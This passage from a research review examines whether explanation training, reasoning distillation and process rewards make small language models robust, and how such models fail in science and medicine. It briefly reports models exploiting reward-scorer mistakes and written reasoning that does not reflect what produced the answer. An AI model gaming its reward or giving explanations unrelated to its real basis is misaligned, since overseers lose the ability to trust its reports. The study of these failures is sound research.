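An attribution penalty acts on a measurement, however imperfect, of which input words affected the answer. The nearest equivalents for generative models act on text that the model writes:

- Explanation-based fine-tuning trains the model to write a person's reasons along with the answer.
- Reasoning distillation trains it to write a larger model's reasoning along with the answer.
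- Process rewards give it credit during reinforcement learning for sound steps as well as for a correct answer.

When the explanation comes before the answer, the fine-tuning loss for one example is

loss = −ln *P*(explanation | question) − ln *P*(answer | question, explanation)

where the words after each bar are what the model has already read or written. The second term trains the model to answer with the explanation in view, but nothing forces it to use the explanation. If a shortcut in the question already predicts the answer, that term can be low whatever the explanation contains. The explanation also dominates training. If it has 20 tokens and the answer has one, the answer contributes only one of the 21 terms in the loss.

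There was still good reason to expect the method to help. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that it is much harder for models to produce correct explanations from spurious patterns than to produce correct labels from them. For example, a model may be able to guess from the word "not" that one sentence contradicts another, but that word alone isn't enough to explain why.

### Planted shortcuts

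Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested the idea on four tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they selected 1,000 training examples in which an irrelevant feature, such as the length of the text or the tense of its first verb, perfectly predicted the label. The test examples came from the unfiltered original data. The researchers trained one copy of the model to give only the label and another to write an explanation first, learning from explanations written by people. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters.

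| Task | No planted shortcut: label only | No planted shortcut: with explanation | Planted shortcut: label only | Planted shortcut: with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| Language inference | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| Choosing the more sensible sentence | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Spotting offensive posts | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

Explanations helped most on fact-checking and language inference, where ordinary fine-tuning had made the model rely most on the shortcut.

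Explanations helped small models much less than large ones. Averaged over tasks and shortcuts, they added 6.9 points for the largest GPT-3 but only 1.8 for the smallest, which has 2.7 billion parameters. When no shortcut was planted, explanations lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 13.2 points. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models write worse explanations and that learning to write them competes with learning the label. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, however, got 95% of the largest model's gain.

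They also gave each training example an explanation from a different example with the same label. On the two tasks where they tested this, the swapped explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the examples' own explanations. More than a quarter of the benefit therefore did not depend on the explanation being about the example.

The planted shortcuts were unusually strong, which favours the method. When Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one shortcut in the language inference task, explanations helped only if the shortcut's correlation with the label was above about 0.8, and many real shortcuts are probably weaker than that.

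### Shortcuts already in the data

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) studied shortcuts already in the data. They trained six models of 140 to 774 million parameters on language inference and commonsense questions. Their tests included HANS and questions on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer.

Written explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when they were trained on only a few thousand language inference examples. With tens of thousands of examples, explanations made most of the models less robust on some tests. They lowered the T5 models' HANS scores at every training set size. Within each family, larger models benefited more.

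These models wrote the explanation after the label, so the explanation could not have affected the label at test time. Any benefit must have come from how training on the explanations changed the models' parameters.

A larger and more recent model showed a similar effect. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral to rate how natural a conversation sounds, using ratings and explanations from other language models. They then replaced the explanations with random words. Averaging their results over seven test sets gives these mean squared errors, where lower is better:

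| Text added to the ratings in training | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 |

Scrambled words from the right kind of explanation gave just over half the benefit of real explanations. The scrambled words contain no argument, but they still carry some information, since a word like "robotic" probably appears more often with low ratings.

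The improvement mostly carried over to other conversations. When a model trained on one collection rated another, explanations reduced the error in 27 of 30 comparisons. However, the same language models had supplied the ratings for every collection, so these comparisons did not test the models against a different rating standard. Shah and colleagues did not test typos, rewordings or attacks.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

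Reasoning distillation can pass on a teacher's weaknesses even when all the examples are correct. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct maths solutions from three 32-billion-parameter teachers. The students did about equally well on ordinary problems whichever teacher they had, but those taught by AM-Thinking were worse at recovering from misleading reasoning than those taught by QwQ or Qwen3. AM-Thinking itself was also worse at this than the other two teachers.

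This is good evidence for the training claim, since students of the same architecture and size differed in brittleness depending on their teacher. It also means developers can't choose a teacher by accuracy alone. Perhaps some teachers recheck their steps more often, and the students learn to do the same.

Poor reasoning can also teach a shortcut directly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) argues that when the teacher's reasoning doesn't support its answer, a small student learns to link the question to the answer without using the reasoning. Its proposed method gives more weight to examples whose reasoning supports the answer and trains the student to revise incorrect reasoning. This method improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

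Even good distillation leaves some brittleness. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that distilled reasoning models did better on average than ordinary models on a simple puzzle, but their scores still varied widely between versions of the puzzle that required the same reasoning.

Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, found that distillation can help one model and harm another. They asked models to check worked solutions to equations such as 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5. The usual first step is to subtract 2*x* from both sides. Doubling both sides first is unusual but equally valid, so a model that rejects a solution for starting this way is brittle. The table shows the percentage of solutions for which each model correctly judged whether all the steps were valid. Both models exceed the ten-billion-parameter limit for small models.

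| Model and training | Usual solutions | Unusual solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, no extra training | 98.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, explanations from Gemini | 89.6 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, no extra training | 86.5 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, ordinary fine-tuning | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, explanations from Gemini | 56.3 | 41.9 |

The comparison between the two kinds of training is not quite fair, because ordinary fine-tuning used 27,000 examples and the Gemini version used 4,000.

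Qwen mostly learned from Gemini's explanations to accept unusual steps rather than check them. Its accuracy on valid unusual solutions rose from 16% to 86%, which would have looked like a success if the test had contained only valid solutions. But it then caught only 29% of the unusual solutions that led to a wrong answer, and 11% of those that contained a mistake but ended with the right answer.

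### Rewarding reasons as well as answers

In reinforcement learning, a program can often check a final answer reliably, but the result doesn't show which steps helped. A second model can score the steps, but *VeriGate* (2026) explains that this scorer may be biased and that the model being trained may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

Rewarding correct reasoning steps can still help. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), rewarding only final answers made a model worse than its pretrained version at abductive reasoning (inferring a likely cause from its effects). Giving correct steps a 20% weight in the reward reversed the decline. But rewarding steps is not always necessary for robustness, since the self-play method described earlier taught small models to recover from planted errors by checking only their final answers.

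*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward models, which judge other models' responses during training. A reward model can pick the better response for a bad reason. In one example, people preferred an advertisement partly because the alternative omitted the product's name and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini made the same choice but praised the emojis and formatting.

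They trained two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, to list reasons and then give a verdict. The reward was

reward = score for the reasons × score for the verdict

The verdict scores 1 if it matches the human choice and 0 otherwise. The reasons score higher when more of them match the human reasons and when the matches come early in the list. Suppose a person gave four reasons and the model lists three, and its first and third match. The share of matches is 1 out of 1 at the first reason and 2 out of 3 at the third. Adding these shares and dividing by four, the number of human reasons, gives (1 + 0.67) ÷ 4 = 0.42. The model receives 0.42 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

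Compared with rewarding the verdict alone, this raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences and is not swayed by style. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning comparisons, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1%. The next table shows the percentage of the human reasons that the models reproduced, on the kind of data used in training and on creative writing judged by different people.

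| Training | Familiar data | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Reward for the verdict | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the model's reasons less like those people give. Rewarding both the verdict and the reasons raised agreement by 12 points on familiar data but by little more than 1 point on creative writing. The method therefore prevented a decline on unfamiliar data without adding much to what the model could already do. Wang and colleagues did not train a model of ten billion parameters or fewer, and did not test typos or deliberate attacks.

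When rewarded only for its reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted them.

### HypER and chains of scientific papers

In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, to judge chains of medical papers in which each paper should build on the one before. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, decided which papers were related. To make invalid chains, the researchers replaced some of the middle papers with irrelevant ones or switched the chain to another topic partway through.

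HypER learned to rate the link between two papers, to judge whether a whole chain of papers was valid, and to name the papers that didn't belong. Its F1 for judging chains rose from 77% to 85%, and from 50% to 86% when it also saw the hypothesis the chain was meant to support, an average gain of 22 percentage points. It was much worse at naming the papers that didn't belong, with an F1 of 30%.

Vasu and colleagues tested HypER only on the two kinds of corruption it was trained on. The test chains came from different medical reviews than the training chains but covered the same four fields. HypER might not detect other errors, such as a chain with its papers in the wrong order or one that misreports a finding.

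The test data may also contain a shortcut. The researchers balanced the data by cutting long valid chains into pieces of up to five papers. Judging by their counts, roughly 1,500 of the 1,900 valid chains were such pieces, while the invalid chains averaged 10 to 13 papers. A model could do well by calling short chains valid and long ones invalid, and the researchers do not report testing for this. They did rule out a simpler shortcut, the similarity between neighbouring papers, which was about the same in valid and invalid chains.

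The comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from learning about individual links, because the baseline was Phi-3-mini without any training on the task. A version trained only to label whole chains valid or invalid might have gained as much.

### When the explanation is not the reason

The main objection to all these methods is that a written explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Training could then improve the explanation without changing the model's reliance on a shortcut. In Mo and colleagues' drug-name tests, described earlier, Olmo 3 7B rarely mentioned the ending of a drug's name even when the ending seemed to drive its answer.

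Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested the link between reasoning and answers in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions about a passage by first naming the question type and the relevant facts. They trained some copies on correct reasoning and others on reasoning that named the wrong type and facts but always ended with the right answer.

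The false reasoning did not consistently lower accuracy. In one example, the question was where a man had worked while also employed at Haigazian University. A Llama model trained on false reasoning wrote that it needed a fact about a Royal Air Force college, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". Correct reasoning led to a correct answer on only 28% of the test problems.

The training with false reasoning is an extreme case, because the model could reach the right answers only by learning to ignore the reasoning it wrote. It shows that a small model's explanation can have no effect on its answer, but not that this is usually so.

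One reply is that explanations can be useful in training even if they are not faithful, meaning that they don't describe how the model reached its answer. Ludan and colleagues take this view and don't claim that their explanations are faithful. This reasonably defends the accuracy gains, but it means nobody can use the explanations to check whether the model has stopped using a shortcut.

Another reply is that small models' written reasoning may better reflect how they reach their answers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) studied distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters and up. It compared how early a probe could read the final answer from a model's activations with how early a monitor could infer it from the written reasoning. A large gap suggests that the model had already reached its answer before writing the reasoning that appears to lead to it. The gap was smaller in smaller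 models, probably because they less often have the answer before they start reasoning.

However, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more. Both findings could be true, since a small model might need its reasoning to find an answer and still fail to follow it accurately. The results may also depend on how researchers test faithfulness. They often corrupt the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, but *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that the format of the corrupted text can distort the results. For instance, a model might copy an answer stated at the end without using the earlier steps.

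Developers can also train models to explain their answers better. *RSAT* (2026) trained small models to cite the parts of a table that support their answers. Larger models scored higher on its faithfulness measure, which has a maximum of 1. Scores rose from 0.85 at about 1.5 billion parameters to 0.98 at 7–8 billion for Qwen models, and from 0.48 to 0.97 for Llama models. But a model can cite a cell that supports its answer without having used that cell to find the answer.

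*Introspective Coupling* (2026) comes closer to answering the objection, because it builds explanations from the model's own behaviour. The researchers remove a cue from the input, such as a hint, and record whether the answer changes. They then train the model to describe that effect correctly, while a second term in the loss keeps its answers mostly unchanged. A model trained this way might report that it called a drug an antibiotic because of the "-cillin" ending. That would help a user notice the shortcut, but the model would still use it.

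## What does this mean for using small models in science and medicine?

Small models can do useful work in science and medicine, but only if someone tests them on the variation found in real records and checks their output. Training can remove some failures, such as adopting a wrong first guess. But it cannot enable a model to tell when a plausible table of data is false, and a small model can store only a limited amount of medical knowledge, so those problems need other safeguards.

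### Work that carries on after the data go wrong

A scientific agent is a language model that works through a research task in steps, sometimes with tools such as a statistics program. Later steps use the results of earlier ones, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into tasks of 3 to 13 steps. They ran each task with and without a planted flaw and compared the results.

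When the flaw was in the data or statistics, average accuracy fell from 93.9% to 49.5%, with drops of 34 to 53 percentage points depending on the model. Task progress, the share of steps in which the agent did what the step required, fell by less than 4 points, so someone watching the agent would have seen it complete its steps as usual.

One of their examples compares genetic variants in two groups. Two of the 6 variants from the control group and 2 of the 19 from patients were of a type called missense, a difference of 2/6 − 2/19, or 22.8 percentage points. The researchers then changed the label of one control variant. The agent calculated 1/6 − 2/19 and reported 6.1 points. The original row also contained a second code that marked the variant as missense, so an agent that could still see it might have noticed the mismatch. When altered data contain no such clue, a careful person would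 also get the wrong answer, so the failure is not brittleness in the sense used here.

Other flaws had very different effects:

| Flaw | Average accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Scientific terms replaced with equivalents | 5.2 |
| Units or scales changed | 5.5 |
| A second source contradicts the first | 5.7 |
| A false result credited to a citation | 11.2 |
| A false premise | 25.6 |
| Altered data or statistics | 44.5 |
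| An unsupported causal claim | 87.7 |

The changes to terms and units come closest to ordinary brittleness, and they lowered scores by about 5 points. Two conflicting sources did much less harm than one corrupted source, probably because the agent could see the conflict, which is a reason to give an agent an independent copy of important data. The causal flaw worked like a leading question. In one example, the agent correctly said that a single experiment without a control could not establish a cause, but it named a causal effect when the next question asked what effect the experiment demonstrated.

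Mistakes also tended to stay hidden and then persist. With altered data, 58% of failures appeared only after at least two more steps. Across all the flaws, the agent recovered by the end only 17% of the time when an error spread beyond the step where it first appeared.

None of the eight models tested is small, so the study cannot show how much worse a small agent would do. The models were GPT-5.5 and 5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash. The earlier tests with planted arithmetic errors suggest that an untrained small agent would struggle. The study does show that choosing a model by its accuracy on intact tasks can mean picking the one that does worse on flawed tasks. GPT-5.6 scored 96% on intact tasks and Claude Opus 5 scored 89%, but when the task contained a false premise, GPT-5.6 scored 65% and Claude Opus 5 scored 72%.

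### Scientific networks that don't read text

Many AI systems used in science are not language models. In *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested networks from five fields: climate modelling, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, the physics of quarks and gluons, and wireless communication. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input disrupted the predictions in every field, but the pattern of failures differed from field to field.

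The details come from what appears to be an earlier version, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024). *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* compared random noise with changes of the same size chosen by one gradient step. In a model of air flow over a wing, moving the surface points by 3% at random usually left the error in the predicted pressure below 10%. Movements of the same size chosen by the gradient step nearly always pushed the error above 10%, and sometimes to 20%. In a network that picks the best radio beam for a phone, a disturbance of about 5% chosen the same way cut the data rate from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second.

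Random noise is usually a better guide than adversarial attacks to how a model will perform in everyday use, because the errors of real instruments aren't chosen to do harm. But the difference is smaller when a network has few inputs. If it has only one, noise moves that input either up or down, and half the time that is the direction an attacker would choose.

The 2024 version concludes that the vulnerability is an inherent property of AI systems, but its experiments don't support that. They don't include adversarial training of the five networks, and the paper says elsewhere that the question is unresolved. It also describes a network with mostly untrained random weights that withstood most of the attacks much better on a standard physics equation. These results are limited evidence about language models, which read tokens instead of measurements, but they do support testing each scientific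 application separately.

### Molecules, materials and medical questions

Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string. Ethanol can be CCO, OCC or C(C)O, depending on the starting atom. Switching between them is an ideal meaning-preserving perturbation because a program can confirm that all three describe the same molecule.

Language models do worse when a molecule's string is rewritten in another valid form. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, gave 38 open-weight models questions with exact answers, such as how many rings a molecule has. The ten best all scored lower when the string started from a random atom or the rings were written in another valid way. All ten have at least 20 billion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to small models. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the scores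 of OpenAI's o3-mini models fell by about 40% on a shortest-path question when the strings were randomised.

More training on chemistry is not enough by itself. Bartmann and colleagues found that nearly all the chemistry models did worse than the general models they were built from, and were on average 18 points less likely to give an answer in a valid form. Training on varied notation does help. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), a chemistry model's predictions depended on the notation after ordinary fine-tuning, and training on randomised strings reduced that dependence.

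A laboratory can also avoid the problem by converting every string to one standard form before giving it to the model. It has to use the same software each time, because different programs produce different standard forms of the same molecule (*Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation*, 2025). *SAT* (2026) proposes a tokeniser designed to give the same tokens for every notation of a molecule, which would build the conversion into the model.

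Materials scientists face a kind of instability that is different from brittleness. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models on tasks such as predicting a crystal's electrical properties, and found that the performance of GPT models on the same questions varied by 9–43% over 18 months as the models changed. This is a good reason to use a small model, since a laboratory can keep the file and rerun the same model years later.

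In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) asked small models 200 medical exam questions from the MedQA collection, each in five wordings. The models ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, as they might in a rural clinic. The table shows percentages for the four models trained to follow instructions. The first column counts a question as correct if the model's most frequent answer was right.

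| Model | Most frequent answer correct | Accuracy with the worst wording | Same answer in all five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.0 | 35.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.0 | 43.5 | 35.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0 | 34.0 | 41.0 |

Gemma 2 was the most consistent model and the least accurate. It gave the same answer to all five wordings of 127 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy on these questions was therefore 39%, about the same as its overall score. A doctor who rephrased a question to check Gemma 2's answer would have learned almost nothing from getting the same answer again.

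Hariprasad advises against telling a small model to answer as a physician, a wording that lowered Phi-3 Mini's score to 26.5%. That advice doesn't suit every model, because Llama 3.2 got its best score on another medical test, PubMedQA, with similar wording. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer small models probably contain more medical knowledge.

Medical models that read images have similar problems. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that rewording changed the most sensitive model's answers 11 times as often as the least sensitive model's on the same test, and it attributes the differences between models to architecture and training choices.

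### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a small model screens 10,000 patient records for a rare drug reaction, which 200 of them describe. On clean text, it correctly classifies 95% of the records that describe the reaction and 95% of those that don't. Typos and unfamiliar abbreviations lower its accuracy by 5 percentage points.

| | Clean text | Ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
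| Reactions missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 490 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 28% | 16% |

A drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% doubles both missed reactions and false alarms. Accuracy is also a poor way to compare tools here, because a program that never flags anything would be right about 98% of the records while missing all 200 reactions. If a missed reaction does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the noisy model's 20 missed reactions and 980 false alarms add up to 20 × 100 + 980 = 2,980 units of harm, compared with 20,000 for the program that flags nothing.

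In practice, errors often cluster, though the example so far spreads them evenly across the records. Suppose the records come from 20 hospitals, each with 500 records and 10 reactions, and one hospital prints a standard warning about drug reactions at the foot of every letter. If the model flags every letter from that hospital and handles the others as it handles clean text, overall accuracy is again about 90%, but deleting the warning would restore most of the lost accuracy.

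A worse failure barely changes average accuracy. If a hospital has its own abbreviation for the reaction, the model may miss all 10 of that hospital's cases. That lowers overall accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point, even though the screening has failed all of those patients.

Clustering also weakens the obvious remedy of asking three times and taking the majority answer. Suppose each of three answers is wrong for 10% of the records. If the errors are independent, at least two answers are wrong with probability

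3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

which leaves 280 errors instead of 1,000. But suppose that all three answers are wrong on the same 600 records and that only the remaining errors are independent. Then the vote still leaves about 650. Shared errors on that scale are realistic, since 77 of the 120 questions on which Gemma 2's most frequent answer was wrong drew the same wrong answer in every wording.

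Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, found just as little benefit from voting. When they tested Llama 3.1 8B on 11 sets of biomedical questions, taking the most common of 64 answers raised its accuracy only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

### Testing on local variation

A useful test starts with the changes that happen in a particular laboratory or clinic. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests instruments that drift out of calibration, missing data, contaminated samples and contradictory papers, and says that a system should detect when its assumptions no longer hold. *Evaluating the Performance and Robustness of LLMs in Materials Science Q&A* (2024) used text changes ranging from realistic to adversarial. A hospital could collect a few hundred of its own records, have a clinician mark the right answers, then add to them the hospital's own abbreviations, brand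 names and scanning errors.

Borrowed test results are less reliable. In *PSF-Med*, most models changed their answers more often on images from unfamiliar collections.

The test should also include changes that ought to alter the answer. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* describes removing the pathology slide from a question or replacing it with the wrong one. Neither change detectably lowered the accuracy of SlideChat, one of the models tested, so it was evidently answering from the text alone. A test that only blurred the slide would make such a model look robust.

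The report on such a test should give the results for the worst hospital and the worst wording as well as the average. Gemma 2's worst-case accuracy on the 200 MedQA questions, for example, was only 25%. Small tests also leave the true error rate uncertain. A model that makes no mistakes on 300 cases could still have an error rate as high as 1%, or 100 errors in 10,000 records.

### Letting the model decline

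A model doesn't have to answer everything. Two numbers describe a system that can abstain:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

Abstention lowers the risk only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the screening model, which makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, passes its 2,000 least confident cases to a person, so coverage is 80%. If those cases contain 600 of the errors, 400 remain among the model's 8,000 answers and the risk falls from 10% to 5%. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the person receives only about 200 of the errors and the risk stays at about 10%.

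*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested abstention on scientific claims and biomedical questions with six language models. The system splits a claim into conditions, and a separate small model checks each one against the evidence. Abstaining when confidence was low substantially reduced the risk of error while the system still answered a moderate share of cases. Abstention mattered more than the choice of model, since the six models differed only modestly in accuracy without it.

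The design has weaknesses that matter in medicine. The system's confidence depends only on the condition with the clearest evidence for or against it. For example, if asked whether a drug lowers blood pressure in children, it can answer "yes" with high confidence when the evidence strongly supports lower blood pressure but doesn't mention children. Also, earlier classifiers trained on the MNLI data set learned to rely on shared words, and the checking model was trained on the same data, so it may have learned similar shortcuts.

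High confidence at one stage of a project is a poor guide to results at later stages. *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust* describes an antibody-design project in which AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, gave consistently high confidence scores, but a program used later in the project produced widely varying estimates of binding energy for the same designs.

### Looking things up and asking for a second opinion

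A small model can make up for some missing knowledge by retrieval, which means searching a document collection and adding the relevant passages to the prompt. Kelber, Jobst and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*, built a research assistant around the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The assistant sorts each question by type before searching and sends factual queries, such as who wrote a paper, to a database. Good retrieval partly compensated for the model's small size, but size still mattered for complex reasoning. The results were also sensitive to search quality, prompt length and unfamiliar subjects.

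The medical results of Thapa and colleagues are less encouraging. Retrieving the two most similar solved questions and showing them to Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy from 44.4% to between 51% and 53%, but asking it to reason step by step without retrieval gave 51.6%. Retrieved text may also be wrong or contain the kind of misleading sentence that led models to wrong answers in earlier experiments.

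A check on a model's answer is most useful when it is likely to fail in different ways from the model. In the antibody study, renaming parts of a protein's description ruined the predictions of ESM3, which relies on the sequence, but not those of ProNet, which relies on the structure. Both failed when the atoms' positions were noisy, so even two very different models can share a weakness. An ordinary program is a better check wherever one exists. It can recompute a percentage, compare two columns of a table or confirm that a dose is within the permitted range, and a typo in the surrounding text won't affect the arithmetic.

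Larger models are good candidates for hard cases because they know more and often stand by a correct answer better. Thapa and colleagues made models begin their response with an unsure wrong guess, along the lines of "I think the answer is X, but I am not sure". They then measured accuracy on the biomedical questions:

| Model | Accuracy without the guess | Accuracy with a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
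| MedReason 8B | 50.4% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on medical reasoning | 56.1% | 45.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 63.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 68.2% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7% | 68.0% |
| o4-mini | 74.4% | 74.3% |

MedReason copied the guess in 86% of its wrong answers, while the guess had almost no effect on o4-mini. Larger models were not always more robust, since the performance of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell more than that of the 32-billion-parameter QwQ.

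Using a larger model only for hard cases can save a lot of money. If the larger model costs 50 times as much per record, running the small model on all 10,000 records and the larger one on 2,000 of them costs about a fifth as much as running the larger model on all of them. But the small model has to recognise which cases are hard, and a hospital may not be allowed to send records to an outside company. The larger model also needs clean data, as the planted flaws in the agent tests showed.

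### When retraining is the right answer

Training can greatly reduce some failures. Thapa and colleagues added hesitant wrong guesses to a quarter of the medical training examples, followed by reasoning that led to the right answer. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B lost 19.3% of its accuracy when given a wrong guess. Afterwards it lost 4.9%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1 (5.1%), and its accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly. It still answered far fewer questions correctly than DeepSeek-R1, because learning to resist wrong guesses doesn't add medical knowledge. The test guesses also resembled those in training, so the model might still accept a false laboratory result that is stated confidently.

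*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained MedGemma 4B, which answers questions about medical images, to be both accurate and consistent. After training, the model changed its answers 69.6% less often when questions were reworded, and part of the improvement carried over to other collections of images. Rewarding accuracy as well as consistency kept the model from giving the same answer to everything.

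Results like these determine which safeguard to use. If a failure comes from notation or layout, standardising the input is usually the simplest fix. If retraining removes the failure, including on kinds of variation absent from training, the clinic can keep its small model and retest it after each update. If the failure persists because the model lacks knowledge or can't follow the reasoning, more training on reworded questions is unlikely to help, and those cases should go to a person, a database or a larger model.

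The risk of failure also depends on who can write the model's input. A laboratory that processes its own measurements mainly has to deal with ordinary noise, while a public service has to expect that some people will look for inputs that make the model fail. Adversarial training protects a small model best against attacks similar to those it was trained on.

A specialised small model can still be the best tool available. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion. But specialised training can remove abilities that users take for granted. Hariprasad's study included Meditron 7B, which had been trained on medical papers and guidelines but not to follow instructions. On PubMedQA, it failed to give a usable "yes", "no" or "maybe" 99% of the time.

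### What the law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, already includes a general requirement that medical software perform repeatably and reliably in its intended use.

The EU AI Act of 2024 is more specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle. They must withstand errors and inconsistencies as far as possible, and their makers must take suitable measures against adversarial examples. These duties do not yet bind medical device makers. The Act as passed applies them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so a laboratory's own materials model need not meet these requirements.

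In the United States, binding quality rules require makers of many medical devices to validate their designs, and a revised version took effect on 2 February 2026. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more detailed but not binding. The FDA's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommends that makers report performance for relevant groups of patients and monitor it after release. It also lists deliberately altered inputs among the security threats to consider. Final guidance from December 2024 explains how makers can get advance authorisation for planned changes, such as retraining, which makes it easier to repair brittleness after a device is on sale.

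Some software for clinicians falls outside US medical device rules if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A small model's written explanation may not meet that condition, because it can leave out the cue that produced the answer.
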